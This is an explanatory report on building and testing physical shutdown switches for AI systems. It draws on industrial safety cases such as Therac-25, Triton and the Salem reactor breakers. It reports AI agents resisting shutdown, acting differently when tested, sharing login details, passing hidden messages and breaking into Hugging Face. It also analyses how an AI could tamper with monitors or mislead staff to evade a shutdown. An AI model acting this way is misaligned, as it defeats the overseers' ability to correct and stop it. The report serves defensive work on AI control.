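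The parking-brake comparison raises the separate question of who holds the control. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, since many countries would not accept a foreign power being able to turn off their chips. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to reassure those customers. But the objection has little force when a company installs a switch on its own servers and keeps the key. Nvidia accepts optional software controls that the user operates.

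### Rosenfeld's weekly breakers

In the blog post *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) suggests fitting mechanical circuit breakers to the power inputs of data centres, internet providers, mobile carriers and large network switches. The breakers would need no special chips and have no internet connection. Once a week, every breaker in the world would trip at the same moment unless a human operator at its site had intervened in the previous three hours.

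An AI system would find it hard to interfere with the breaker directly, because the breaker has no network connection, but the trip condition could cause needless outages. If the scheme covered 10,000 sites, their operators would have to prevent 520,000 trips a year. Missing only 1 in 1,000 through illness, lateness or a jammed door would cause 520 needless outages a year, or ten a week.

In an emergency, the breakers would trip only if the operators chose to do nothing. The operators would have to hear about the danger, believe the warning and agree to let the power go off before the weekly deadline. After years of keeping the power on every week, an operator who heard nothing would probably do so again. An AI system could therefore avoid the shutdown by staying unnoticed or by persuading operators that nothing was wrong. Even if everyone cooperated, an emergency that began just after the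 deadline could continue for almost seven days.

Even a successful worldwide trip would be dangerous. It would take down the internet and mobile networks that people would need to coordinate the restart, and remove an enormous load from power grids at once. Breakers on a building's power inputs could also leave some data centres running on batteries and generators. Rosenfeld acknowledges that older broadcast systems would have to work during the outage, and that people might not foresee an emergency or follow the procedure.

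The same mechanism would make more sense in a laboratory that tests risky agents. The laboratory could put a mechanical timer between the batteries and the test racks, set it for a few hours, and require an operator to complete a short list of checks before each reset. If the operator forgot to reset it, the laboratory would lose part of an experiment. An operator who was unsure about the results could let the timer run out.

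## Keeping the shutdown beyond the system's reach

A well-chosen trip condition is of little use if the fault that should trigger the shutdown also disables it. Two radiation machines from the 1970s and 1980s provide a nearly controlled comparison because they had the same software fault but different protection against it.

### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 were medical accelerators, which treat tumours with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company, CGR, made the Therac-20 by adding a computer to an older machine that could run without one. They kept the older machine's safety hardware, including circuits that monitored the electron beam independently of the computer. AECL designed the later Therac-25 around its computer from the start. Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25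 Accidents* that the company relied more on software for safety and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection.

Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died.

One overdose happened in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the patient needed electrons, and quickly changed the entry to "e". One part of the program had already read the first entry and missed the change, while another part positioned equipment in the beam for electrons. The software apparently had no check that the two settings matched. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. According to Leveson and Turner, later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescription.

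The machine did shut itself down, but only after about 0.3 seconds. Its display then showed an underdose, with 6 of 202 units delivered, and labeled the stop a "treatment pause". The operator, who was used to harmless pauses, pressed the key to proceed, and the machine shut down again with the same error. The patient died five months later. A second patient at the same hospital received an overdose from the same fault in April and died within three weeks.

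The Therac-20 contained this fault too. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped on a Therac-20 up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, then the problem stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist there, found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the same software error. On the Therac-20 the error was only a nuisance because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

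The circuits worked because they monitored the beam directly and could keep it off regardless of what the program commanded. This doesn't show that hardware is safer than software in general, since AECL blamed an earlier overdose on a faulty microswitch. Leveson and Turner also warn against attributing the accidents to any single cause. AECL's safety analysis was poor too. It left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion without justifying the figure.

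The fuses in Chicago had been blowing ever since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody traced the cause until the same fault had killed people elsewhere. Protection that makes a fault harmless can also leave it undiscovered, so someone has to investigate when the protection trips.

AECL's recall of the Therac-25 in 1987 added hardware safeguards against software errors. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that engineers still often replaced hardware backups with software, and often put the ones they kept under software control. An AI shutdown switch would have the same problem if it opened only on a command from a management server.

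### How process plants separate safety from control

Chemical plants and refineries have a control system that keeps temperatures, pressures and liquid levels where the operators want them. Under IEC 61511, an international standard for these industries, they normally also have a separate safety system that does nothing until a measurement passes a safety limit, then shuts down all or part of the process.

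The separation matters when, for example, a tank's level sensor sticks at a low reading. The control system opens the inlet valve to fill the tank and keeps it open. If the safety system uses the same sensor, it gets the same low reading and lets the tank overflow, so the failure that created the danger also disables the protection. In its guidance on the standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2003) uses an example like this to explain why a shared sensor needs special analysis, and says that sharing one is rarely justified, even for the least demanding safety functions.

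The guidance lists four things that designers generally separate:

- the sensors that measure the process
- the logic that decides whether to trip
- the final elements, such as valves or breakers, that carry out the trip
- the wiring between them

If the two systems have to share a valve, the safety system must be able to override the control system. Designers usually do this by connecting the safety system directly to a device that cuts power to the valve's actuator. The control system can still command the valve to open, but the command no longer has any effect.

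The safety system can remain separate and still send the control system a copy of its sensor reading through an isolator. Comparing that copy with the control system's own reading may reveal a faulty sensor. The guidance also allows the two systems to share a cabinet or other equipment if failures and maintenance work on the control system can't dangerously affect the safety system. According to the guidance, an operator may also need a manual shutdown independent of both systems, and the process should normally restart only after a person takes some action.

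The IEC (2016) has since revised the standard. Manufacturers now sell products that combine control and safety. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry safety group, wrote guidance to help buyers check that these products still meet what it calls the fundamental requirement for separation.

### Triton

A separate safety system can still be vulnerable if someone can reprogram it. In 2017, according to a US indictment, an employee of a Russian defence research institute and his co-conspirators hacked a refinery outside the United States and installed malware, which security researchers named Triton, on its safety system. The malware was allegedly designed to stop the safety system from working while the plant appeared to run normally, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*.

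The malware caused a fault instead, and the safety system responded by shutting down the refinery twice. No court has tested these allegations, but they fit how a good safety system should behave, since it should stop the process when it has a fault itself. The refinery was also lucky, because attackers who made no mistake might have left it running without protection and with no sign of a problem.

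Nobody can reprogram a fuse link. To change when it melts, someone has to go to the pole and fit a different one. Fixed logic is hard to adjust when the site grows or a new danger appears, but it is still worth having at the last switch. Programmable monitors can add other conditions that trip the switch, as long as they can't prevent the fixed parts from tripping it.

### Immediate and controlled stops

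IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. *Stop Categories*, a page by the robot maker Universal Robots, summarises them for robot arms. A Category 0 stop removes the power immediately. A Category 1 stop brings the machine to rest in an orderly way and then removes the power. A Category 2 stop brings it to rest and leaves the power on.

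A robot arm holding a heavy part may do more damage if it suddenly goes limp than if it slows down first, so Category 1 is often the safer choice. But Category 1 cuts the power only after the machine has stopped, so a machine that fails to stop would stay powered. The designer therefore needs a separate timer that cuts the power at a fixed deadline, whether or not the machine has stopped.

For an AI system, Category 0 means immediately opening the power switch between the batteries and the racks. Category 1 means first asking the system to stop, then opening the same switch at a deadline, whether or not it has complied. Category 2 is suitable only for a pause, because the chips are still ready to run the model and the software that halted it can usually start it again.

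A site could have a button for each of the first two categories and use the Category 0 button when a minute's delay could do serious harm. Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function*, a guide from a maker of motor drives, says that an emergency stop should need only one person's action.

Neither category is much use to an aircraft in flight, because cutting its power would probably cause the crash the shutdown was meant to prevent. Aerospace engineers therefore developed a different kind of protection, which removes the untrusted controller's authority and leaves the machine running.

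### Handing control to something simpler

In run-time assurance, a monitor watches a machine while a complex controller runs it. If the machine approaches a dangerous condition, a simpler backup controller takes over or corrects the commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) emphasises that the monitor works the same way whatever the main controller is, including a person or a neural network. Engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time someone retrains the network.

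In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted that the jet would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. If a vehicle is at distance *d* from a wall and moving towards it at speed *v*, its brakes slow it at a rate *a*, and the monitor takes time *t* to react, then it can still stop as long as:

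*d* − *vt* − *v*²/2*a* ≥ 0

A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 125 metres to stop from 100 miles per hour, or 44.7 metres per second. A reaction time of a tenth of a second adds 4.5 metres, so the monitor has to intervene at about 130 metres. This calculation uses no trained model, and an engineer can check every term in it.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested run-time assurance on a small wheeled rover with a learned controller. They divided one computer chip into two isolated parts. The neural network ran in one part, under an ordinary operating system with internet access. The other part, which had no internet access, read distances from a laser scanner and sent commands to the motors, so the network could only propose a speed and a direction.

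The monitor limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle and to 1 metre per second when it came closer. If it came closer still, the rover stopped, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. Nesti and colleagues tested these zones by commanding the rover to drive towards a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second, and found that the zones left enough room to brake. In ordinary runs along a 20-metre corridor, the network drove well and the monitor intervened little.

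Protection at the sides was weaker because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and wider side zones would have caused many false stops. Nesti and colleagues accepted smaller zones partly because the network's output could not exceed 1 metre per second. But that limit was in the untrusted part of the chip, and their test set-up allowed a simulated attacker to multiply the network's speed. A reviewer should look for hidden dependences like this one, where a safety calculation assumes something about the component it is supposed to guard against.

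The most demanding of these tests used a full-size aircraft, though it was flown by a human pilot rather than a learned controller. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, fitted a run-time assurance system to a modified F-16 and flew it five times in September 2024. The system repeatedly predicted the path the jet would take if it began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. As the predicted path came closer to a limit, the system gradually replaced the pilot's commands with those of the manoeuvre.

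The pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, but the jet stayed between them. In another, the pilot steered hard towards a boundary on the map for about 25 seconds, but the jet didn't cross it. The system passed all 14 tests, although the force on the pilot briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a *g* because the controls took a moment to respond.

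These results are good, but the adversary was a pilot who could act only through the control stick and so couldn't rewrite the monitor or feed it a false altitude. An AI system with access to the monitor's computer might do both.

Protection of this kind also reduces performance. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes a test in which a small drone under a neural controller stood in for an inspection spacecraft. The monitor kept the drone within its speed limits but intervened so often that the drone missed some of the points it was supposed to inspect.

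### Limits that an engineer can write down

Run-time assurance works best when people can state the danger as a measurable limit, such as an altitude or a distance. Some dangers in a data centre can be stated this way. A network link that carries 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second could send out the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1's weights in about 65 seconds. If the operator wants no more than 200 gigabytes to leave, and the switch takes 10 seconds to disconnect the link after it trips, up to 125 gigabytes could leave in those 10 seconds. The switch therefore has to trip when 75 gigabytes have left.

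Nobody can write a similar inequality for an AI system that is persuading an engineer to share a password. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a way to check AI agents' proposed changes to cloud infrastructure, draws the same distinction. A fixed gate can ensure that no change goes through without the required approvals, but the judgement that a change is safe remains probabilistic.

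The backup is simpler in a data centre than in an aircraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a safe controller doesn't need to match the abilities of the learned one. For most AI services, the backup can be switching the model off. If the model runs cooling pumps or other machinery, someone has to build a simple controller that can take over.

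### Ho's argument about hardware

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued at a conference in September 2025 that AI safety work depends too much on software. According to *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models* (Gülen, 2025), Ho said that such work assumes that the hardware is secure and "that you can pull the plug on the hardware". He called models "really devious" and said he wanted to make sure that pulling the plug would work.

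According to Gülen, Ho gave no example of a model interfering with its own hardware, but the argument doesn't need one. Any safety program runs on a processor, under an operating system, with power from equipment that often has its own software. If the AI system can alter one of these layers, it may be able to defeat the program without changing the program itself.

His remedies include kill switches in the hardware, constant hardware monitoring, and secure areas within the chips. These would help against a model that controls only ordinary software. But a hardware switch could still be altered, because modern hardware is full of small programs that its makers can update. The Triton malware allegedly targeted a specialised industrial safety controller, so the designer still has to ask who can change the switch.

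The four parts that process plants separate have fairly direct equivalents in a data centre:

| Part | Within the AI system's possible reach | Separate from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Power readings from the chips' own software | A meter clamped to the supply cable |
| Logic | A script on a management server | A relay or other fixed circuit |
| Final switch | A power strip that takes commands over the network | A switch between the batteries and the racks that only the fixed circuit can operate |
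| Wiring | The data centre's ordinary network | A dedicated cable |

One practical arrangement uses a contactor, a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed. The electromagnet's current runs through a single loop of wire that passes through a manual button, a separate timer and a relay controlled by the AI monitor. Opening the loop at any point releases the contactor and cuts the power. If the AI system takes over the monitor, it can keep the monitor from opening the loop, but it can't stop the button or the timer from doing so.

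A broken wire also opens the loop, which triggers a shutdown. Operators who fear false trips may prefer a breaker that opens only when it receives a signal, as some emergency power-off buttons work. A broken wire then causes no outage, but it disables the shutdown without warning. This design therefore requires continuous monitoring of the wire and a way for staff to open the breaker by hand at the breaker itself.

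### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer should follow the physical path from the sensor to the switch, because a diagram may leave out a maintenance cable or a supplier's remote connection. These questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. **Can anything reach the switch over a network?** This includes the management network and any link that the manufacturer uses for support. A password is weak protection, because agents can share login details, as OpenAI's test agents did in 2026. It is better if the switch has no network port.
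2. **Who can change its settings?** Changing a trip limit or installing new software should require a person at the device with a physical key, and preferably a second person. The same goes for a bypass, which disables the switch during maintenance and leaves the site unprotected if someone forgets to remove it.
3. **Does its reading pass through software that the AI system can alter?** If the company uses the system to write or review code for its own management tools, the answer may be yes even if the system has no direct access to them.
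4. **What happens if the switch loses its power, its signal or its sensor?** The reviewer should ask for the answer to each separately, because a switch may open safely when its power fails but stay closed when its sensor sticks.
5. **Can anything close it again without a person on site?** Building-management software that automatically restores power after an outage could undo the shutdown.

The reviewer must also check whether someone could deceive the staff into leaving the switch alone. The operator in Tyler was misled without any deliberate deception. The display showed an underdose, the error message was obscure, the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. AECL then told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient and that it knew of no similar accidents, although it had learned of one in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous summer.

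An AI system could mislead people far more effectively if it writes the incident summaries or answers the engineers' questions. It might also send a message that appears to come from a manager. Staff therefore need at least one source of information that doesn't pass through the system, such as a simple traffic meter on the outgoing cable. They also need permission to press the button when they only suspect a problem.

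Leveson's rule for operator controls is a good basis for the procedure: it should be easy to put a machine into a safe state and hard to put it into a dangerous one. Any authorised person on site can order staff to stop the AI system, and the order needs no confirmation. If staff are told to leave the system running during an alarm, they should confirm, in person or over a telephone line the system can't reach, that the instruction came from someone entitled to give it.

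## Testing that the shutdown will work

A shutdown switch may stay closed for years before anyone needs it. If its contacts weld together in the second year, the servers keep running, and nobody notices until the switch fails to open in an emergency. If the switch instead opens for no reason (a false trip), staff notice at once.

In a proof test, staff periodically make a device do its job to check for hidden faults, and they repair any they find. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, explains that the chance of a hidden fault grows until someone finds and repairs it.

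Melting a fuse link destroys it, so makers test samples. *Certified Test Report* (Hassing, 2004) describes tests by the manufacturer ERMCO to check that a series of transformer fuses melted in the times on their published curves. In the short-circuit tests, every fuse interrupted the current in less than two cycles, or 33 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid. S&C Electric Company's *TCC Number 123–6* (2018) bases its curves on the lowest test results and allows for up to 10 per cent more current in most sizes, so a link shown melting at 100 amperes in a given time may need 110.

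Testing a sample of fuse links gives good evidence about the rest because links of one type are nearly identical and have no moving parts. Sample tests can't show whether a crew fitted the right link or whether the tube will swing freely. A data centre's power switch has moving parts and site-specific wiring, so staff should test it in place. The cable-destroying kill switches in the *Guillotine* design are more like fuse links, so testing them would have to rely on samples.

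### How likely the switch is to fail

Let λ be the rate of dangerous hidden failures and τ the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the device is broken is close to zero. Just before the next test, it is about λτ. An emergency could come at any time in between, so the average chance that the device fails when someone needs it is about half of that:

chance of failure on demand ≈ λτ ÷ 2

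Suppose a switch has 2 dangerous hidden failures per million hours and staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Then λτ/2 is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088, so the switch would fail in about 0.9 per cent of emergencies.

With a second identical switch in series, opening either one cuts the power. If the switches fail independently, the chance that both are broken at time *t* after a test is about (λ*t*)². The average over the test interval τ is (λτ)² ÷ 3 = 0.0175² ÷ 3, or about 0.01 per cent.

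Squaring the average figure for one switch gives 0.008 per cent, which is too low, as Lundteigen and Rausand show in *Calculation of PFD using FTA*. This method ignores the fact that both switches are most likely to be broken late in the interval.

Real switches don't fail independently. A bad batch of parts, a technician's repeated mistake or dust in the room can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose 5 per cent of failures have a shared cause that breaks both switches at once. The method in Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, splits the calculation:

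- Independent failures: (0.95 × 0.0175)² ÷ 3 = 0.00009
- Shared failures: 0.05 × 0.0175 ÷ 2 = 0.00044
- Total: 0.00053, or about 0.05 per cent

The shared cause accounts for 83 per cent of the total, although it causes only 5 per cent of each switch's failures. A third identical switch would therefore add very little. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) uses a slightly simpler formula that gives almost the same result. The 5 per cent is an assumption, and a designer should look for evidence about the particular equipment. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) bases such fractions on operating experience.

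More frequent tests also help:

| Arrangement | Tested yearly | Tested monthly |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 0.88% | 0.073% |
| Two switches, all failures independent | 0.010% | 0.00007% |
| Two switches, 5% of failures shared | 0.053% | 0.0037% |

One switch tested monthly is nearly as good as two tested yearly, provided the test finds every fault and doesn't wear the switch out. HSE warns that tests sometimes miss faults. Suppose a yearly test finds only 90 per cent of them, and the rest stay hidden until someone replaces the switch after ten years. The chance that a single switch fails when needed then rises from 0.88 to about 1.7 per cent, and more than half of that comes from faults the test can't find.

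The shutdown also needs a working sensor and working logic, and their chances of failure add to the switch's. If one relay with a 0.88 per cent chance of failure controls both switches, the total is about 0.93 per cent, nearly all of it from the relay.

A good test record doesn't prove that these figures are right. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a device with the failure rate in the example would pass about 56 yearly tests before its first failure. An operator would need 299 successful tests in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that a switch fails less than 1 per cent of the time. Yearly tests are worth doing because they find broken switches, but the failure rate has to come from experience with many similar devices.

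### The Salem breakers

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had two trip breakers in series on each reactor. Electric power held the control rods above the core. If either breaker opened, the rods would lose power, drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction.

On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 was starting up at 20 per cent power when it lost part of its electrical supply and the water in its steam generators fell too low. The protection system signalled both breakers to open, and neither did. Operators had seen the water level falling and shut the reactor down by hand about 3 seconds later, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*.

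The reactor was off, and nobody realised that the automatic trip had failed. The plant started up again, and on 25 February, at 12 per cent power, the water level fell too low again and both breakers failed again. This time the operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down. (The NRC's *Failure of Reactor Trip Breakers (Westinghouse DB-50) to Open* (1983), a bulletin issued the same day, gives about 30.) The company discovered the earlier failure only on 26 February, when questions from the NRC led it to re-examine a computer printout.

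The automatic signal cut the current to a coil in each breaker, which should have released a latch, but both latches stuck. Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Status Report*, lists dirt, poor lubrication, corrosion and wear among the likely contributors, and gives wear from frequent use as the most probable. The breakers were the same model and had the same poor maintenance, so the second was little protection against the fault in the first. The manual control worked because it also sent current to a separate coil, the shunt trip, which opened the breakers in a different way.

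Earlier failures had given plenty of warning. One breaker on Unit 2 failed in a test in August 1982, and one failed during a real trip on 6 January 1983. The NRC's bulletin lists similar failures at four other plants. Each time only one breaker failed, so the other still shut the reactor down. Staff cleaned and lubricated the Unit 1 breakers in January, and both worked on 20 February, two days before they failed.

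The plant tested the breakers often but not very well. Every week, staff operated them through the shunt trip, which could open a breaker even if its automatic mechanism was stuck. They tested each breaker's automatic mechanism only once every two months. The weekly tests may also have damaged the breakers, since Dircks's list of possible causes includes latch damage from the vibration of repeated operation. According to NRC's *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983), nobody had tested how many operations breakers of this type could survive.

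The NRC then required plants of this design to send the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* lists separate tests of each trip mechanism and tests after maintenance. At Salem, the NRC wanted staff to time the breakers regularly, because a breaker that has started opening more slowly may be about to stick. Its consultants insisted that a new trip mechanism that failed even once in a series of test operations should not go into service.

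### The rule on diverse equipment

Two identical breakers can share a fault, so the NRC also required some plants to have equipment of a different kind. Its 1984 rule, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, covers foreseeable disturbances in which the reactor fails to scram, or shut down rapidly. Every pressurised water reactor, the type at Salem, must have separate equipment that automatically starts the emergency water supply to the steam generators and stops the turbine. This equipment must be independent of the reactor's trip system and different from it, from the sensor's output to the device that carries out the action.

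The rule requires a second, different scram system only at pressurised water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox. Westinghouse made Salem's reactors, so they didn't need one. NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, a 2003 review, explains that Westinghouse plants can generally relieve more pressure and so tolerate a failed scram better. At these plants, the separate equipment mainly limits damage while operators find another way to stop the reactor.

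The review found no total failure of a reactor protection system in the United States since 1984. Automatic scrams (emergency shutdowns) had fallen from about 4 per reactor per year in 1983 to 0.5 since 1997, so the systems had fewer occasions to fail. Even so, the NRC estimated the chance of failure at between 1.8 and 57 in a million, and expected to need many more years of experience to narrow the range. An AI developer with a few new shutdown switches has far less experience to rely on.

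In the contactor arrangement, an electromagnet holds a switch closed until someone cuts its current. This design is safe if a wire breaks, but the switch could still stick. Salem's automatic trip also worked by cutting the current to a coil, and it failed because the latch stuck. A site could put a contactor in series with a breaker that has a shunt trip, preferably from another maker, and test each separately.

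### When the arithmetic stops applying

The formula λτ ÷ 2 gives the share of time a switch spends broken. That share equals the switch's chance of failing in an emergency only if emergencies are unrelated to the switch's faults.

A capable AI system could break that assumption. Suppose it can disable the switch and does so for one hour a year, just before doing something that would make staff try to shut it down. The switch would then fail in every real emergency, even though it is out of order for only 0.011 per cent of the year, which looks about as good as two independent switches tested yearly.

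A second identical switch wouldn't help much, because a method that disables one would probably disable the other. In the formula, the shared fraction rises from 5 per cent towards 100, and the advantage of a second switch disappears. Operating records can't be used to estimate the rate of such failures, because it depends on what the system can do and may change with the next version of the model.

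The system might also behave differently during a test. In the SurvAIval experiments, agents that knew they were being evaluated acted to protect themselves somewhat less often than those that didn't. A system could comply with every practice shutdown and still resist a real one.

The arithmetic is still useful for parts the system can't influence. A designer could reasonably use it for two contactors with fixed wiring and no network connection, since failures from dust and worn springs don't depend on the model's goals. It would be a mistake to calculate a similar figure for a shutdown instruction or a script on a management server, however many tests they have passed.

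### A test programme for an AI installation

A shutdown test has to check that the computers go off even when the backup power works, whereas tests of a data centre's batteries and generators check that the computers stay on. The tests below are for a data centre with a switch between the batteries and the racks. The switch has a wire loop that a button, a timer or a monitor's relay can open.

| Test | What staff do | What counts as a pass |
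|---|---|---|
| Each trigger alone | Trip the switch from the button, the timer and the relay on separate occasions | It opens each time, about as quickly as before |
| Sensor to switch | Send dummy data out of the site until it reaches the limit | The network link disconnects without anyone's help |
| Full disconnection under load | Cut the power while the model is doing its normal work | Every rack loses power and stays off |
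| Shutdown on backup power | Open the utility feeder, wait for the generators to take over, then cut the power to the racks | The racks go off while the generators are still running |
| Loss of backup power | Disconnect the normal and backup supplies to the shutdown circuit | The switch opens, or an alarm sounds and staff can still open it by hand |
| Interference | Give testers the AI system's accounts and permissions, and ask them to keep the switch closed | They fail |

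The full disconnection should be tested under load because a switch that opens easily with no current may not interrupt full current. Testing under load may also reveal a forgotten second power path or software that restarts the model in another hall. The first test is best done before the site has customers. After that, an operator could test individual triggers monthly on a few racks and the whole site yearly, and repeat the relevant tests after any maintenance. Frequent testing could wear out the switch, so its maker should say how many operations under load it can survive.

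Some drills should be unannounced, because a shift that expects a drill will probably have someone standing near the button. The planner also has to keep the date from the AI system, which may be able to read calendars, work orders and staff messages, so it is a good idea to record the date only on paper. The utility still needs to know when a large site is about to drop its load, but the planner can warn a named contact there by telephone.

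Staff should measure the time from the order to a confirmed stop, as well as the time the switch takes to open. An unannounced drill might go like this:

| Event | Minutes after the order |
|---|---|
| Night shift receives the order | 2.0 |
| Someone reaches the button and presses it | 6.5 |
| Switch opens | A tenth of a second later |
| Meters on the rack cables read zero | 6.6 |
| A second person confirms that every rack is off | 11.0 |

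A faster switch would make no noticeable difference here, but a button nearer the control room might save several minutes. Before the button was pressed, about six copies of Llama 3.1's weights could have left over a 100-gigabit link. If that is unacceptable, the network needs a cutoff that triggers without the night shift having to press a button.

Confirmation that the AI system has stopped has to come from outside the system and the software it can alter. Staff can read meters on the cables between the switch and the racks, check a traffic meter on the outgoing line, and walk through the hall. The person who confirms the shutdown should preferably not report to the manager who runs the service.

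If any part fails, the AI system should stay off until staff have repaired the part and tested it again. Running the system without protection during repairs can cancel part of the benefit of a second switch. If the operator takes both switches out of service for a month whenever either fails, the chance of having no working shutdown rises from 0.05 per cent to about 0.33 per cent. Lundteigen and Rausand find a similar effect in their example.

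The record of each test should list the mechanism that stopped the system, the load at the time, the measured times, the instruments that confirmed the stop, and anything that went wrong. An entry of only "shut down successfully" is of little use to a reviewer, because Salem's staff could have written the same on 22 February.

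## When the system is also running somewhere else

A transformer stops working when a line worker disconnects it, but an AI model can keep running elsewhere, because its operator, or anyone else with a copy of its weights, can run it in many buildings at once. Each running copy is called an instance, and opening a switch stops only the instances behind it. Apart from the possibility that a system resists shutdown, this is the main difference between an AI system and the transformer.

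### Where other copies come from

Operators make most copies themselves. A company with many customers runs replicas in several data centres, so that a failure in one doesn't interrupt the service, and it keeps the weights in storage as a backup. The company controls all of these copies and should have a list of them. To stop them, it mostly has to coordinate the shutdown, but it also has to stop the software that moves requests to a working site.

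If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, the developer can no longer stop every copy. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect it to be very hard to prevent the use of powerful weights once malicious actors or the public have them. Their paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, is about how governments could halt AI development. It suggests measures to take in advance, including better security for weights and limits on open release.

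A system that had spread by itself would be worse still. Nobody would have a list of the copies, some could be on machines whose owners knew nothing about them, and any copy that survived could make more.

An agent can also act in many places while its model runs in only one, by sending commands over the internet to other companies' machines. In that case, cutting the power to the model stops the agent everywhere, but it doesn't stop any ordinary programs the agent has left running.

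### Four conditions for a local cut

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the other components depend on it or someone can interrupt them too. Together with the assumptions behind the simple case for switching AI off, this gives four conditions:

1. People notice the activity in time.
2. They can locate the hardware it runs on.
3. No other copy can continue it.
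4. Stopping it does no greater harm than letting it run.

A training run at a single site most resembles the transformer. The operator knows which building it is in, and customers don't yet depend on an unfinished model, so stopping the run loses little besides computing time. The third condition needs more care because training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive stages, and researchers may already be testing one of them on other machines. The operator may also notice a problem late. OpenAI says its agents first left messages for one another during training runs in May 2026, and that the people in charge of incident response still didn't understand what those messages meant in early July.

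A commercial service is easy to locate but hard to stop at a single point. If the operator switches off one data centre, the others take over its requests, including the harmful ones. This redundancy keeps the service available to a hospital, but it also keeps the harmful activity running. Harmful requests are hard to spot among ordinary ones, and the fourth condition may fail as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system and still find stopping it very difficult, because the organisation has no workable alternative. The operator needs a way to stop one customer or one version of the model at every site, and customers with critical work need something to fall back on.

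How an agent on rented servers can be stopped depends on where its model runs. Often the rented machine holds only a short program that sends requests to a developer's model. The developer can then stop the agent by refusing those requests, wherever the machine is. Axios describes a similar commercial product, Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt anything from one request to a whole company's account and blocks the login details the agent needs.

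If the rented servers hold the weights themselves, the cloud company has to shut them down. It can switch off one customer's machines without much effect on anyone else, but first someone has to trace the harm to that customer. The agent may also have accounts with other cloud companies, so the third condition is the most doubtful here.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of these conditions because both companies and an outside investigator have published accounts of it. The outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

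OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are approximate because the investigators had to rely on AI models to read most of the transcripts, and they caught those models making mistakes.

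The agents got in by combining previously unknown software flaws with login details that they found on the public internet. They used machines belonging to several organisations:

- OpenAI's sandboxes, and the internal server that supplied them with software
- a customer's test application at Modal, a cloud company, which the agents used as a relay
- an account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, where they stored files
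- 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face

The models themselves appear to have stayed on OpenAI's hardware throughout. The main events were:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 12 | Many of the agents stop at about the same moment, around 01:30 UTC |
| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
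| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 23 | OpenAI staff report that all work with that family of research models has stopped |
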